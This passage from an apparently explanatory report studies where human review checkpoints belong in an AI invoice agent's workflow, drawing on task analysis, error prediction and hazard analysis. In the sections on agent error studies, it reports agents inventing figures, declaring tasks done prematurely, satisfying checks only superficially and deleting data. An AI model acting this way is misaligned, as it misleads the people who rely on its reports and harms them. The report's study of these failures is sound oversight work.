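The US Navy wanted a version of cognitive task analysis that its course designers could use without a background in psychology. In response, *Applied Cognitive Task Analysis (ACTA) Methodology* (Militello, Hutton and colleagues, 1997) presented three shorter interviews and a table for combining the results.

In the Task Diagram interview, which takes about 20 minutes, the expert breaks the task into three to six steps and says which require the most skill. For operation 3, a clerk might list finding the difference, working out the cause, asking the right person and deciding whether to pay. The clerk would probably mark working out the cause and deciding whether to pay as difficult, and the analyst would spend the remaining time on those two steps.

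The Knowledge Audit uses short examples instead of the CDM's single long incident. Each question asks about something that research has found experts do better than novices. The questions below are adapted from the ACTA guide, and the answers are illustrative.

| Aspect of expertise | Question | A clerk's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | What do you pick up that a new clerk would miss? | This supplier writes two-line emails, so a long one asking for payment today is odd |
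| Anomalies | When did something expected fail to happen? | Nobody chased an invoice that was six weeks late, and it turned out the supplier had cancelled it |
| Tricks of the trade | What shortcuts do you use? | When this supplier ships short, I wait a week because the rest usually comes |
| Improvising | When did the standard procedure not work? | The buyer was on leave, so I asked the machinist how many parts had arrived |
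| Equipment | When would trusting the system have misled you? | On Monday mornings, when Friday's deliveries are missing |

After each example, the interviewer asks which cues and strategies the clerk used and why a newcomer would find this hard. Militello and colleagues included the equipment question because novices tend to believe whatever their equipment shows. The question is especially useful for anyone who will later review an agent's work.

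In the Simulation Interview, the analyst gives the clerk a difficult case, which can be on paper. The clerk works through it and names the main decisions. For each decision, the analyst asks what the clerk would do, what they think is going on, which information led them to that view, and what mistakes an inexperienced person would make. If several clerks work through the same case, the analyst can see where they disagree.

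The results go into a Cognitive Demands Table with columns for the difficult element, why it is difficult, common errors, and the cues and strategies that experts use. One row from the firefighting interviews covers where to search after an explosion. Novices start at the source, as they should in most other incidents, while experienced commanders start where people are most likely to be. A row for operation 3 might cover how to tell a short shipment from a false invoice, which can look the same on paper. A newcomer may email the sender to confirm the quantity, but a fraudster will confirm it too. An experienced clerk checks whether this supplier often ships short and whether anything else about the request is new.

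### How much experts leave out

Having a senior clerk write instructions for the agent on how to resolve a mismatch would be much cheaper, but research on surgeons suggests that the clerk would leave out many of the decisions. The usual explanation is that long practice makes a skill automatic, so experts are no longer conscious of parts of what they do.

Sullivan and colleagues filmed three colorectal surgeons teaching a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. All three were known in their department as outstanding teachers, and the researchers had told them to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. The researchers then interviewed the surgeons using cognitive task analysis (CTA) and drew up a checklist of 26 steps and another of 16 decision points. While teaching, the three surgeons had explained how to do 50%, 30% and 26% of the steps, and had mentioned 43%,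 25% and 38% of the decisions.

In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012) asked ten trauma surgeons to describe how to insert an emergency shunt (a temporary tube) into the artery of the thigh. Four did so from memory, five had instruments and visual aids in front of them, and one, chosen at random, had a cognitive task analysis (CTA) interview. The surgeons without CTA left out nearly 70% of the necessary decision steps. The account from the single CTA interview was about 70% more complete and accurate.

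*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) had a better standard for comparison, because its list of steps for opening an airway through the neck drew on interviews with three additional surgeons. The three surgeons under study left out 73% of the decision steps when they taught the procedure. In later interviews, they described 44% of all steps before the interviewer prompted them and 66% afterwards. Even with prompting, a cognitive task analysis interview with one expert missed about a third of the steps. This is a good reason to interview several experts, and Militello and colleagues recommend three to five.

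These studies are small and not very independent. The first two share authors, and the third took place at the same university as the first. Clark and colleagues had only one surgeon in the CTA condition. Sullivan and colleagues used a single analyst to build their checklists from interviews with the same surgeons they were scoring. A checklist built from CTA will also tend to favour CTA, and none of the three studies tested whether the omitted decisions would have changed what happened to a patient. Still, the omissions are so large that better studies would probably find a smaller effect rather than none. It is harder to say how far the effect carries over to accounts work. Surgery involves trained hands and eyes, whereas a clerk mostly reads and writes, and may be able to describe more of the work.

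### Whether two analysts reach the same result

An analysis is a weak basis for placing checkpoints if another analyst would have identified different decisions. In one of the few tests of this, Militello and colleagues recruited 23 graduate students with no experience of CTA. Twelve studied how fire commanders size up a fire, and 11 studied how naval electronic warfare technicians assess threats from the signals they detect. All attended a two-hour introduction. About half then had a six-hour workshop on ACTA, while the others planned their own interviews. Each student led one interview, watched another, and filled in a Cognitive Demands Table.

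The ACTA tables were good by several measures. Raters judged that 93% of the entries concerned thinking and not just facts or actions. Experts in the two fields estimated that 95% and 90% of the content was knowledge only experienced people were likely to have. The students were also consistent in the broad types of information they collected. For example, all the ACTA tables covered how experts assess the situation.

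Militello and colleagues also tried to measure agreement on individual entries, but gave up because they could not decide whether "look of the smoke" and "color and movement of smoke" were the same entry. From an informal reading, they concluded that most students had not produced identical demands. They partly blame the students' unfamiliarity with the fields and the small number of interviews, which is plausible. They nevertheless say the results strongly suggest that ACTA is reliable. That seems too generous, since an analyst needs to identify the particular decisions, not just their type.

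The ACTA group also didn't do clearly better than the students who planned their own interviews. The groups were small, and everyone had learned about the Cognitive Demands Table in the introduction, so some of those students may have used it to plan their questions. Knowing what to look for may provide much of ACTA's benefit, and a developer could learn that in an afternoon.

Two experts, both electronic warfare instructors, rated whether the students' changes to a training manual were important, and they agreed on only 34% of the changes. They had served on different types of ship, where the job differs. Clerks at two factories might disagree for the same reason.

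The evidence for the CDM is somewhat more reassuring, but it concerns a different point. Militello cites studies in which people described the same incident in the same way three and five months later, and in which separate coders classified the interviews similarly. These results suggest that the accounts are stable and that coders can agree on their content, but they don't show that two interviewers would draw out the same cues. An analyst placing checkpoints could run a simpler test by having two people interview different clerks about operation 3 and seeing whether both identify the same decisions.

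### Work without a fixed procedure

Cognitive task analysis interviews need a task that somebody already does. An agent given a broad assignment, such as reducing late deliveries, may take a route that no employee has taken, which leaves interviewees with no incident to recall and no sequence of steps to diagram.

Cognitive work analysis, which Jens Rasmussen and colleagues developed at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory in the 1980s, may suit such work better. The analyst maps the constraints on the work and leaves open the steps for completing it. In the five phases of Kim Vicente's 1999 version, the analyst examines the purpose and resources of the system, the activities it requires, the possible strategies for each activity, the division of work between people and machines, and the skills that the people need.

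For the late deliveries, the first phase might show that the company wants parts on time without holding too much stock, depends on a few suppliers it cannot replace, and must keep each supplier's prices secret from the others. The agent may try anything within those constraints. A checkpoint belongs at any step where the agent is about to cross one, such as sharing one supplier's price with another or threatening to drop a supplier the company cannot replace.

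This resembles a list of action types, but the entries come from a study of what the work is for. A serious gap is that a map of constraints covers what could happen but not how likely it is, which makes the p × c criterion hard to apply. The analysis also has no strict procedure, so it is hard to tell a good one from a bad one. For the invoice agent, whose goals and order of work are mostly clear, HTA with a few CTA interviews is more practical.

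### Operation 3 in detail

*Dissecting cardiac surgery* shows how the two methods can fit together. The researchers divided coronary bypass operations into a hierarchy of steps, then used video clips to help nine experts recall their thinking at each step. From these accounts, the researchers identified 137 cognitive processes, including 33 decision points and 43 pitfalls. An analyst could do the same on a smaller scale by taking operation 3 from the tree and asking clerks about recent mismatches.

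Suppose a supplier sends an invoice for 400 brackets at $23 each, but the warehouse has recorded only 360. If the record is right, the company owes $920 less than the invoice states. The clerk knows that this supplier often sends part of an order first and the rest later. On the same day, another supplier, normally patient, demands immediate payment for goods that have no delivery record. After the interviews, the analyst can sort the clerk's cues by where they are found and who could use them.

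| What the clerk uses | Where it is now | Can the agent use it? |
|---|---|---|
| 400 brackets invoiced, 360 recorded | Invoice and delivery record | Yes, already |
| A demand for payment today | The supplier's email | Yes, already |
| Seven short shipments in the last 20 orders | Scattered across old delivery records | Yes, if it can search them |
| Three years without a payment reminder | The clerks' mailboxes | Yes, with access to the mail |
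| Friday's deliveries missing until Monday afternoon | The clerks' heads | Yes, once somebody writes it down |
| A promise the buyer made on the phone | The buyer's memory | Only if the buyer reports it |
| How many brackets are on the shelf | The warehouse | No, somebody has to go and count |

The agent can already see the demand for payment, but not the three years of silence that make it suspicious. It also can't see whether the supplier of the 40 missing brackets regularly ships short or never has, which affects how the clerk interprets the shortage. In both cases the clerk compares the event with a history, which the company could give to the agent.

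Only the last two rows depend on a person, and neither requires special skill. The buyer was on the phone, and the warehouse clerk can walk to the shelf. This suggests dividing operation 3 into finding the likely cause (3.1), getting any missing information (3.2), and deciding whether to pay in full, pay in part or wait (3.3). Operation 3.2 is the clearest case for involving a person, and the agent needs that person to answer a question, not approve its work. Without the list of cues, an analyst told only that "resolving mismatches takes judgement" might have put a checkpoint on the whole operation.

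### From expert judgement to human review

An agent's work doesn't necessarily need human review wherever experts use judgement. CTA describes how people reach a decision, and an agent may reach an equally good one by other means. The clerk probably remembers the most annoying short shipments. An agent with access to the delivery records can count all of them, and may well predict better than the clerk whether the missing brackets will turn up.

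The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes an AI system that detects the eye disease diabetic retinopathy from images. Recognising the disease is a skilled judgement, and in controlled tests the system was about as accurate as human specialists. But it proved unusable in clinics in Thailand because of conditions that researchers discovered only in the field. Interviews about how specialists read an image would have drawn attention to the part the system did well.

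CTA can also direct attention away from an agent's worst errors. If an interviewer asks a clerk which steps require skill, the clerk won't mention reading the total on a scanned invoice, because any clerk can do it. Yet some of the agents Wang and colleagues recorded made up figures when they couldn't read a bill. An analyst who followed the Task Diagram would set invoice reading aside in the first 20 minutes. Finding such errors requires data on how agents fail, which interviews with people can't provide.

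Expert judgement can also be wrong. Suppose the clerks held 40 payments last year because a supplier seemed too eager, and one of the 40 invoices was false. Whether the rule is a good one depends on how much that invoice would have cost and how much the delays annoyed the 39 honest suppliers. In Hoffman's Knowledge Audit, after an expert describes noticing something that others missed, the interviewer asks, "Were you right?" The company can check the answer against its payment records before it gives the rule to an agent or a reviewer.

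Despite these objections, CTA is useful even if other evidence determines where the checkpoints go, because it shows what a reviewer must know and see. An approval request for the brackets that gives only the amount, the supplier and the purchase order would give the clerk almost no information about the mismatch. A better request would state that 40 brackets are missing, that this supplier shipped short on seven of its last 20 orders, and that the missing items arrived within a week in six of those cases. This is still short enough to satisfy IMDA's advice about approval requests. The interviews also help the company choose the reviewer. Klein and MacGregor warn that rank and years of service don't always indicate expertise, so the clerk who deals with this supplier every month may be a better reviewer than the head of accounts.

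This reply seems right, but the interviews concern the clerks' old job, in which they handled each invoice from the start and formed impressions along the way. A clerk who sees only the agent's summary will not have those impressions. Militello says that researchers at MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, adapted the Knowledge Audit to teams of people and machines in 2018. The Simulation Interview could also help. Before the agent goes live, an analyst could show the clerks mock approval requests, some with deliberate errors, and ask what else they would want to see before approving the payment.

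## Estimating which subtasks fail and at what cost

Interviews with clerks show what makes an invoice hard for a person, but to apply the p × c criterion to the agent, the analyst needs to know how each operation can fail, how often it does, and what a failure costs. The analyst can list the possible failures using methods that ergonomists have tested. The frequencies are harder to estimate, because there are no standard error rates for invoice agents and the rates for people don't apply to them.

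### SHERPA step by step

Embrey presented the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach (SHERPA) at a nuclear power conference in 1986. The analyst starts from a finished HTA and checks each bottom-level operation against a fixed list of error modes, which are specific ways an operation can go wrong, such as leaving out a check or selecting the wrong item. Harris, Stanton and colleagues set out the procedure in *Using SHERPA to Predict Design-Induced Error on the Flight Deck*. For operation 4.1, finding a trusted contact at a supplier whose bank details have changed, the procedure might go as follows.

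1. The analyst classifies the operation as action, retrieval, checking, selection or communication. Finding a phone number is retrieval.
2. The analyst goes through the error modes for that type and keeps the credible ones. In retrieval, the operator may get no information, the wrong information or only part of it. The agent could plausibly take the phone number from the new invoice instead of the supplier file, which would be wrong information.
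3. The analyst writes down the consequence. If a fraudster sent the invoice, the agent calls the fraudster, who confirms the new account.
4. The analyst names a later operation where the error could still come to light, or writes "none". Operation 4.2, getting confirmation, will appear to succeed, so the entry here is "none".
5. The analyst rates probability and criticality as low, medium or high. For probability, low means the error hardly ever occurs, medium that it has occurred once or twice, and high that it occurs frequently. This error might get a low and a high.
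6. The analyst proposes a remedy. Software could block calls to any number that is not in the supplier file.

The whole list has 24 error modes. Ten are action errors, such as acting at the wrong time, in the wrong direction or on the wrong object. Six are checking errors, such as omitting a check, leaving it incomplete or applying it to the wrong thing.

In their analysis of an automatic landing, Harris and colleagues identified an error in which the pilot turns the heading knob when trying to change the speed. The autopilot may then try to steer toward the speed value and leave the approach path. The researchers rated the error's probability as medium, meaning it had happened "once or twice". When they surveyed 46 pilots of that aircraft, 78% said they had made this mistake. The method had found a real error, but the probability rating was much too low.

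### How accurate the predictions are

The same study is one of the better tests of SHERPA. Eight engineering graduates with no background in aviation or human factors learned the method, received an HTA of the landing, and predicted the errors pilots would make. They repeated the exercise four weeks later. Harris and colleagues compared the predictions with 57 types of error that the pilots had reported.

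Each analyst received a score on a sensitivity index, which averages the share of real errors the analyst predicted and the share of possible errors that no pilot reported and the analyst correctly left out. A perfect analyst scores 1, and one who predicts every conceivable error scores 0.5. Analysts averaged 0.68 on their first attempt and 0.71 on their second. On the first attempt, they each predicted between 29% and 80% of the real errors, and nearly half of their predictions were errors that no pilot had reported. The correlation between an analyst's first and second attempts was about 0.7.

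The analysts' pooled results look far better, with 52 of the 57 errors predicted and only four false alarms. However, each analyst alone had raised at least 29 false alarms on the first attempt, so the pooled figures must use a different way of counting and probably overstate the method's accuracy. The researchers also drew many of their survey questions from the HTA they gave the analysts, which made pilots less likely to report errors the HTA had missed. Using several analysts still seems sensible, given how much they differed.

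Stanton and Baber compared SHERPA with informal judgement in *Error by design*. Groups of 36 students predicted the errors people would make when buying a chocolate bar from a vending machine, and observers recorded nine types of error in 75 real purchases. Students who used SHERPA predicted more of these errors than students who had only a general lecture and video on human error, but they also raised more false alarms. When students repeated the analysis in a second experiment, their attempts correlated only moderately, at 0.4 to 0.6.

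Experts may do better. Baber and Stanton's SHERPA analysis of ticket machines on the London Underground predicted 12 types of error, and observers saw nine of them in more than 300 transactions. The analysis also took far less time than the observation. But the study had only two analysts, so it is weak evidence about experts in general.

All these tests scored whether analysts named the right errors, but none tested whether they rated probability correctly, which the p × c criterion requires. SHERPA is therefore a reasonable way to identify what might go wrong, but a poor way to estimate how often. Its false alarms matter less for agents than for pilots, because a company can run the agent on thousands of test invoices and drop the predicted errors that never appear.

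### Which error modes carry over to agents

Several groups have recently catalogued the mistakes agents make. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 recorded runs in software engineering, computer use and science. People marked the mistakes, and language models sorted 6,967 of them into categories that the researchers had mostly fixed in advance. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) has a similar list for agents that search for information and combine it, which is closer to invoice work. Many of SHERPA's error types have a counterpart in at least one of these lists. The examples on the right are invented.

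| SHERPA error mode | Counterpart in agent studies | The invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Check omitted | No verification; constraint check omission | Never looks for a delivery record |
| Right operation on wrong object | Wrong target; entity disambiguation error | Matches the invoice to a supplier with a similar name |
| Wrong information obtained | Extraction or parsing error | Reads $13,400 as $18,400 |
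| Retrieval incomplete | Partial output read | Reads the first page of a two-page invoice |
| Operation incomplete | Incomplete edit | Updates the account number but not the bank code |
| Operation too little or too much | Wrong parameters | Pays for 400 brackets when 360 arrived |

A few SHERPA error modes, such as misaligning a control, make little sense for software, but others apply in unexpected ways. For example, an agent that mistakes a credit note for a bill, and so pays a supplier who owes the company money, has made the error SHERPA calls "operation in wrong direction".

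The gaps in SHERPA are more serious. Rahman and colleagues' categories include inventing facts, remembering a step that never happened, declaring the task done too early, and satisfying a check only superficially. None of these fits well under SHERPA's error modes. An analyst could file an invented total under "wrong information obtained", but that would suggest the agent had misread something, and the remedy would probably be a clearer scan. If an agent makes up totals, every total needs to be compared with the document. SHERPA also has no error mode for repeating a correct action. Agents often repeat a failed action unchanged, and an agent that resends a payment after a slow response from the bank could pay the supplier twice.

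SHERPA classifies outward behaviour, but many agent failures begin in reasoning. In Rahman and colleagues' data, faulty actions made up 45% of all mistakes but only 24% of first mistakes. Errors of reasoning and planning made up 46% of first mistakes and caused most of the faulty actions. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in 486 failed runs on customer service and coding tasks. The earliest error responsible for the failure occurred during reasoning in 60.7% of the customer service runs and 57.1% of the coding runs.

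SHERPA offers little more than "wrong selection made" for operation 3.3, in which the agent decides whether to pay in full, pay in part or wait. The analyst would learn more from the clerks' answers about what newcomers get wrong and from the agent's failed attempts.

Precise categories of mistakes may not be very useful, so a company would do well to keep its own list short. When Rahman and colleagues had two language models sort the same mistakes, the models agreed poorly on the exact category (a kappa of 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) but reasonably well on ten broad families (0.66). *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) collected more than sixty named categories from 27 papers and merged them into six clusters.

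In the guide from Human Reliability Associates, Furniss proposes extending SHERPA with three groups of failures. The first covers failures of the AI system, such as hallucination, miscalculation and misidentification. In one of his examples, a system meant to find patterns in incident reports returned hundreds of "glass-related" incidents that only mentioned equipment with glass parts. The second group covers failures of people working with AI, such as a reviewer who trusts a wrong recommendation or an operator who can no longer take over. The third covers design failures, such as a system that doesn't allow for how people actually work.

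The extension analyses the reviewer's failures alongside the agent's, which SHERPA users might otherwise forget to do. But it is a practitioner's proposal, and Furniss reports no test of it. Its AI group also omits repeated actions and premature completion, both of which occur in recorded runs. Some evidence suggests that a specialised list could work. Stanton and co-workers compared four methods for predicting design-induced error and found that HET, which was designed for aviation, was the most accurate. It was also more accurate than the pooled predictions of several analysts and methods. A similar comparison would be needed to test whether a specialised list works for agents.

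### Why human error rates don't carry over

Human reliability analysis, a branch of safety engineering, assigns probabilities to human errors and adjusts them for conditions such as time pressure and training. Using a human error rate for "reads a number from a document" to estimate failures in operation 1 would be questionable, because such rates are controversial even for people. Harris and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration, in its guidance, doubts whether anyone can reliably quantify flight crew errors.

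Human error rates would reflect the wrong causes of failure for agents. A tired clerk makes more mistakes late in the day, but there is no reason to expect that of an agent. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists factors that may affect an agent, including its training, its standing instructions, the code that connects it to its tools, and the information it receives. In one of the paper's examples, a customer service agent usually looks up a person's order history but gives generic advice when a limit on requests cuts off access, a cause that human error rates for looking up records don't account for.

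Errors are also distributed differently among agents than among people. If ten clerks each misread 1% of invoices, they will mostly misread different ones. Ten copies of an agent share a model, so if a supplier changes its invoice layout, all ten may misread every invoice from that supplier. The average error rate could be the same in both cases, but the agents could make wrong payments to one company for a month before anybody notices.

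The estimate of p therefore has to come from the agent's own runs, on the company's own kinds of invoice.

### Measuring failure operation by operation

An agent's mistakes cluster, so counting its wrong steps is not enough. In the software runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

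The software figures imply that about 4.8% of steps are wrong in the long run, but a step has only a 3% chance of being wrong when all the previous steps were correct. About 74% of ten-step runs (0.97¹⁰) would therefore be free of mistakes. An analyst who treated the errors as independent and applied the 4.8% rate to every step would expect only 61%, overestimating the number of bad runs and underestimating the number of errors in each. It is better to measure p for each operation when its inputs are correct, and to count a failure only at the operation where it begins. Otherwise a single misread order number would raise the estimates for both reading and matching.

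It can be hard to tell where a failure began. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes labelling the decisive step as costly and often ambiguous. Automated methods don't yet solve this. Rahman and colleagues asked six language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, to find the first mistake in each run. The best result was 26.8% in software and 32.3% in computer use. A small model the researchers trained for this task did better. Qi and colleagues' tool found the responsible step in 52.8% of customer service runs but only 24.4% of much longer coding runs.

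The HTA tree helps avoid much of this problem because it defines a success state for every operation. The company can prepare test invoices for which it already knows the right supplier, order and amount, and compare the agent's records with those answers at the end of each operation. The first operation to end in the wrong state is the one that failed, so nobody has to decide which of forty steps was decisive. This works well for reading and matching, but less well for operation 3, where two good clerks may disagree about whether to pay.

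Checking at the end of an operation also ignores errors that the agent has already corrected. Counting them would make the operation look riskier than it is. In a pilot study of 50 failed runs, Qi and colleagues found 331 errors besides those that caused the failures, and the agents later corrected 61.9% of these 331.

How often an agent recovers depends heavily on its environment. After a first mistake, the agents in Rahman and colleagues' study still solved 72% of software tasks but only 19% of computer-use tasks. The researchers attribute the difference to feedback, since a coding agent can see from a failing test that something is wrong. In 76% of cases, the software agents had not caught the error through reasoning. A payment to the wrong account produces no error message, so the invoice agent probably can't rely on such feedback to recover.

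### How many test runs are enough

Suppose the agent has released n test payments without a failure. If the runs are independent and each fails with probability p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that is still compatible with the record at 95% confidence makes this chance equal to 0.05:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

A hundred clean runs show only that the failure probability p is below about 0.03, and it takes about 3,000 to show that p is below 0.001. A single failure in those 3,000 would raise the upper bound to about 0.0016, and the company would need roughly 4,700 runs in total, with no further failure, to bring it back to 0.001.

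The independence assumption is easy to violate. A company that runs the same invoice 3,000 times learns almost nothing about other invoices. If it runs 3,000 different invoices from 40 suppliers, each with its own layout, and the layout determines whether the agent misreads an invoice, it has in effect tested 40 cases, and the bound is 3/40, or 7.5%. If the person or program checking the results misses half of the failures, the company also needs twice as many clean runs for the same bound.

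Rare operations take far longer to test in live use. If bank details change on 1% of invoices, the company must process about 300,000 invoices to observe 3,000 changes. It will have to stage most of the changes, using both genuine and fraudulent requests.

The bound assumes that future cases resemble the tested ones, but a fraudster who finds a trick that works will use it again, so more runs cannot make the bound reliable for fraud. For operation 4, the company can measure how the agent handles known tricks, but it must estimate p for new ones by judgement.

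### Expected losses for the invoice agent

Some operations happen on every invoice and others only occasionally, so the analyst also needs f, the share of invoices on which an operation occurs. The operation's expected loss per invoice is then f × p × c, where c is the average cost of a failure after any later recovery. All the figures below are illustrative. They leave out operation 6 because an email can usually fix a failed notification.

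| Operation | p | c | f | Expected loss per invoice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the invoice | 0.02 | $50 | 100% | $1 |
| 2. Match it to order and delivery | 0.01 | $400 | 100% | $4 |
| 3. Resolve a mismatch | 0.10 | $600 | 10% | $6 |
| 4. Change the supplier's bank details | 0.02 | $40,000 | 1% | $8 |
| 5. Release payment | 0.001 | $5,000 | 100% | $5 |
| Total | | | | $24 |

Operation 4 has the highest expected loss, although it fails on only one invoice in 5,000. Reading fails on one in 50 and costs the least. A manager who judged the agent by the number of complaints would probably improve reading first. Releasing the payment, which any list of action types would include, accounts for $5 of the $24. The other $19 comes from earlier failures, although a check at the payment might still catch some of them.

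The ranking is less certain than it looks in the table. Suppose the company estimated p for operation 4 by staging 50 changes of bank details, one of which went wrong. The estimate is 0.02, but a 90% confidence interval runs from about 0.001 to 0.09. The expected loss per invoice could then be anywhere from about $0.40 to $37, which would rank the operation anywhere from last to a clear first. Six failures in 300 staged changes would give the same estimate but narrow the range of expected loss to roughly $3.50 to $16. It makes sense to focus most of the testing on operations like this one, where a small error in p has a large effect on the result.

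The same problem affects operation 5. If the company has seen 1,000 clean payments, p could still be as high as 0.003, which would make the expected loss $15.

SHERPA's low, medium and high ratings are too coarse for such questions. An agent that has paid the wrong supplier twice is rated "medium" whether it has processed 200 invoices or 200,000. The ratings are still good enough for deciding what to test first.

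An expected loss also treats one loss of $40,000 as equal to 800 losses of $50. A small manufacturer may reasonably consider the single loss worse if it would leave the company unable to pay wages that month. It could give large losses extra weight, or set a separate limit on the largest loss it will accept.

The costs depend on each other too. A misread total costs only $50 on average because operation 2 exposes most misreadings and somebody corrects them. The table has no row for the much costlier case in which one weakness in the model makes both operations fail.

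### When no single step fails

A more general objection is that harm can arise from interactions between parts of a system that each work as intended. *State of science evolving perspectives on human error*, a review of how ergonomists have studied error, concludes that the field must move beyond individual error to the failure of whole systems. If that is right, inspecting operations one by one will miss some of the worst accidents.

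Rahman and colleagues' data partly support the objection. In about 43% of failed runs, no single mistake was decisive, and the failure built up gradually. The researchers also found 65 unsafe actions, such as overwriting files or deleting data, and 54% of them were at steps that the annotators had marked as correct. Some happened in runs that solved the task.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The annotators judged whether a step took the agent away from a solution, so they could miss harmful steps that didn't, such as deleting somebody's only copy of an experiment. An analyst working through the SHERPA error modes for "free some disk space" might well have anticipated deleting the wrong files. These runs also provide little evidence about interactions between an agent and the people around it.

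Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed, addresses such interactions directly. The analyst looks for inadequate control instead of failed steps. A controller is anything that gives commands to another part of the system, and *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) explicitly includes people, teams, programs and language-model agents. For the invoice workflow, its four stages might look like this:

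1. Define the losses and the hazards that lead to them. The company loses money if it pays an invoice twice, which can happen whenever two parties are able to pay it without knowing about each other.
2. Map who controls what, and what feedback they get. The agent and the clerk can both send payment orders to the bank, and the bank sends back confirmations.
3. Ask how each command could be unsafe. A controller may fail to give it, give it when it does harm, give it at the wrong time, or stop it too soon or continue it too long.
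4. Work out how that could come about. The agent pays on Friday evening, but the bank's confirmation arrives on Monday. On Monday morning the supplier calls, the clerk sees an unpaid invoice, and the clerk pays it by hand.

A company can pay the same invoice twice even when the agent, the clerk and the bank all follow their procedures. A SHERPA analyst who looked only at the agent's "release payment" step would find nothing wrong with it. Software can prevent the second payment by locking an invoice as soon as anyone sends a payment order for it.

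Researchers have begun to use STPA on language-model systems. *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems* (Schulker, 2024) considers a system that answers questions about military planning orders. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes using STPA to find hazards in an agent's tool use and then enforcing limits on where data may flow. Such a limit could stop an account number in an email from reaching the supplier file without a separate confirmation. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) identifies eight hazards that could lead to people losing control of advanced AI.

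Interactions matter more when a company uses several agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that agents that are safe individually may not be safe together. Agents built on similar models may fail on the same inputs, and they may reinforce each other's errors instead of catching them. A company that adds a second agent to check the first one's matches may therefore get much less protection than it expects.

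The available tests don't show that STPA is more accurate than other methods. *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2022) compared it with two other system-level methods. In EAST-BL, analysts map the links between people and machines in a system and consider what happens when each link breaks. In Net-HARMS, they examine how risks in one task affect others. STPA identified the most risks, but all three methods had weak to moderate reliability and validity, with no statistically significant differences between them. The study did not include SHERPA, so it doesn't show whether analysing the whole system finds more of the real risks than going step by step.

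System-level methods can at least be applied before a system exists. *When tomorrow comes* (Salmon, McLean and colleagues, 2024) applied EAST-BL and a related method to an imagined combat aircraft controlled by artificial general intelligence. It identified five categories of risk, two of which conventional safety management had never dealt with. Nobody can yet check such predictions against events.

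STPA also produces a lot of paperwork. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) calculates that a small system with five components and 20 control actions can yield 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. The method assigns no probabilities, so the analyst cannot use it alone to decide which of the 320 scenarios are worth an hour of a clerk's time.

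The objection therefore shows that the table of expected losses is incomplete, but STPA can't replace it. A sensible compromise for the invoice agent would be to use SHERPA and test runs for the operations, and a short STPA where the agent, the clerks and the bank can all act on the same payment. The double payment could then have its own row in the table, with a probability from the company's payment records.

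### Using a language model as the analyst

A language model could reduce the effort all this work takes, provided it follows the method. Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025), in *From Checklists to Chatbots*, tested this with Claude Opus 4.1. The model wrote two scenarios in which a steam generator tube ruptures at a nuclear plant, one simple and one with several further failures. It then analyzed human reliability in both, using a method developed by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Two experts in the method reviewed the result.

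The model's output showed extensive knowledge of nuclear plants. Its scenarios were technically coherent, and it identified the important operator actions. But it skipped the operational narrative, the timeline and the task analysis, which the method requires before analysts look for failures. It split up actions that analysts normally treat as one, and it mixed in terms from other methods. It also named "dominant failure modes" before anyone had calculated a probability, and one reviewer asked what the phrase meant.

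Hildebrandt and Arigi ran a small test of one model and gave the model no plant documents or data on human performance. A current model that had the method's manual and worked through it one step at a time might well complete the missing steps. The unsupported ranking is more worrying for anyone placing checkpoints, because a reader can't tell from a table of plausible values for p whether they come from test runs.

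The software around the model can fail as well. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model to carry out STPA. The hazards it found include an unlogged model call and a report emailed while the tool still shows validation errors.

A company could still use a model to suggest error modes, since a false alarm would only add a few tests. It could check the suggestions by having the model fill in the SHERPA table before testing begins, then comparing the table with the failures that appear in the first few thousand runs.

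## What a human reviewer adds at a checkpoint

Ranking the invoice agent's operations by expected loss shows where errors cost the most. A checkpoint prevents some of that loss only if the reviewer notices the errors, and the case for using task analysis on agents depends on the assumption that people can. Recent studies suggest that people usually miss errors when they approve routine requests, and are much better at noticing them when they look for evidence themselves.

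### The value of one review

Suppose an operation fails with probability p at an average cost of c. The detection rate, d, is the share of errors present at the checkpoint that the reviewer notices. If somebody can repair every error the reviewer notices, the value of one review is

value = p × c × d − r − w

Here r is the cost of the review, mostly the reviewer's time, and w is the average cost of sound work that the reviewer stops by mistake.

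In operation 3, the agent makes a wrong decision on one mismatch in ten, and each wrong decision costs $600, so the expected loss is $60 per mismatch. If a clerk's review costs $5 and catches 60% of the wrong decisions, it is worth $60 × 0.6 − $5, or $31, leaving w aside. In operation 4, the expected loss is $800 per change of bank details. If a clerk calls the supplier on a number already on file, at a cost of $20, and catches 90% of the false changes, each call is worth $800 × 0.9 − $20, or $700. All figures in this example are illustrative.

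The formula also gives the lowest detection rate at which a review covers its own cost.

| Operation | Expected loss each time (p × c) | Cost of review | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the invoice | $1 | $5 | Impossible |
| 2. Match it to order and delivery | $4 | $5 | Impossible |
| 3. Resolve a mismatch | $60 | $5 | 0.08 |
| 4. Change the supplier's bank details | $800 | $20 | 0.025 |
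| 5. Release payment | $5 | $5 | 1 |

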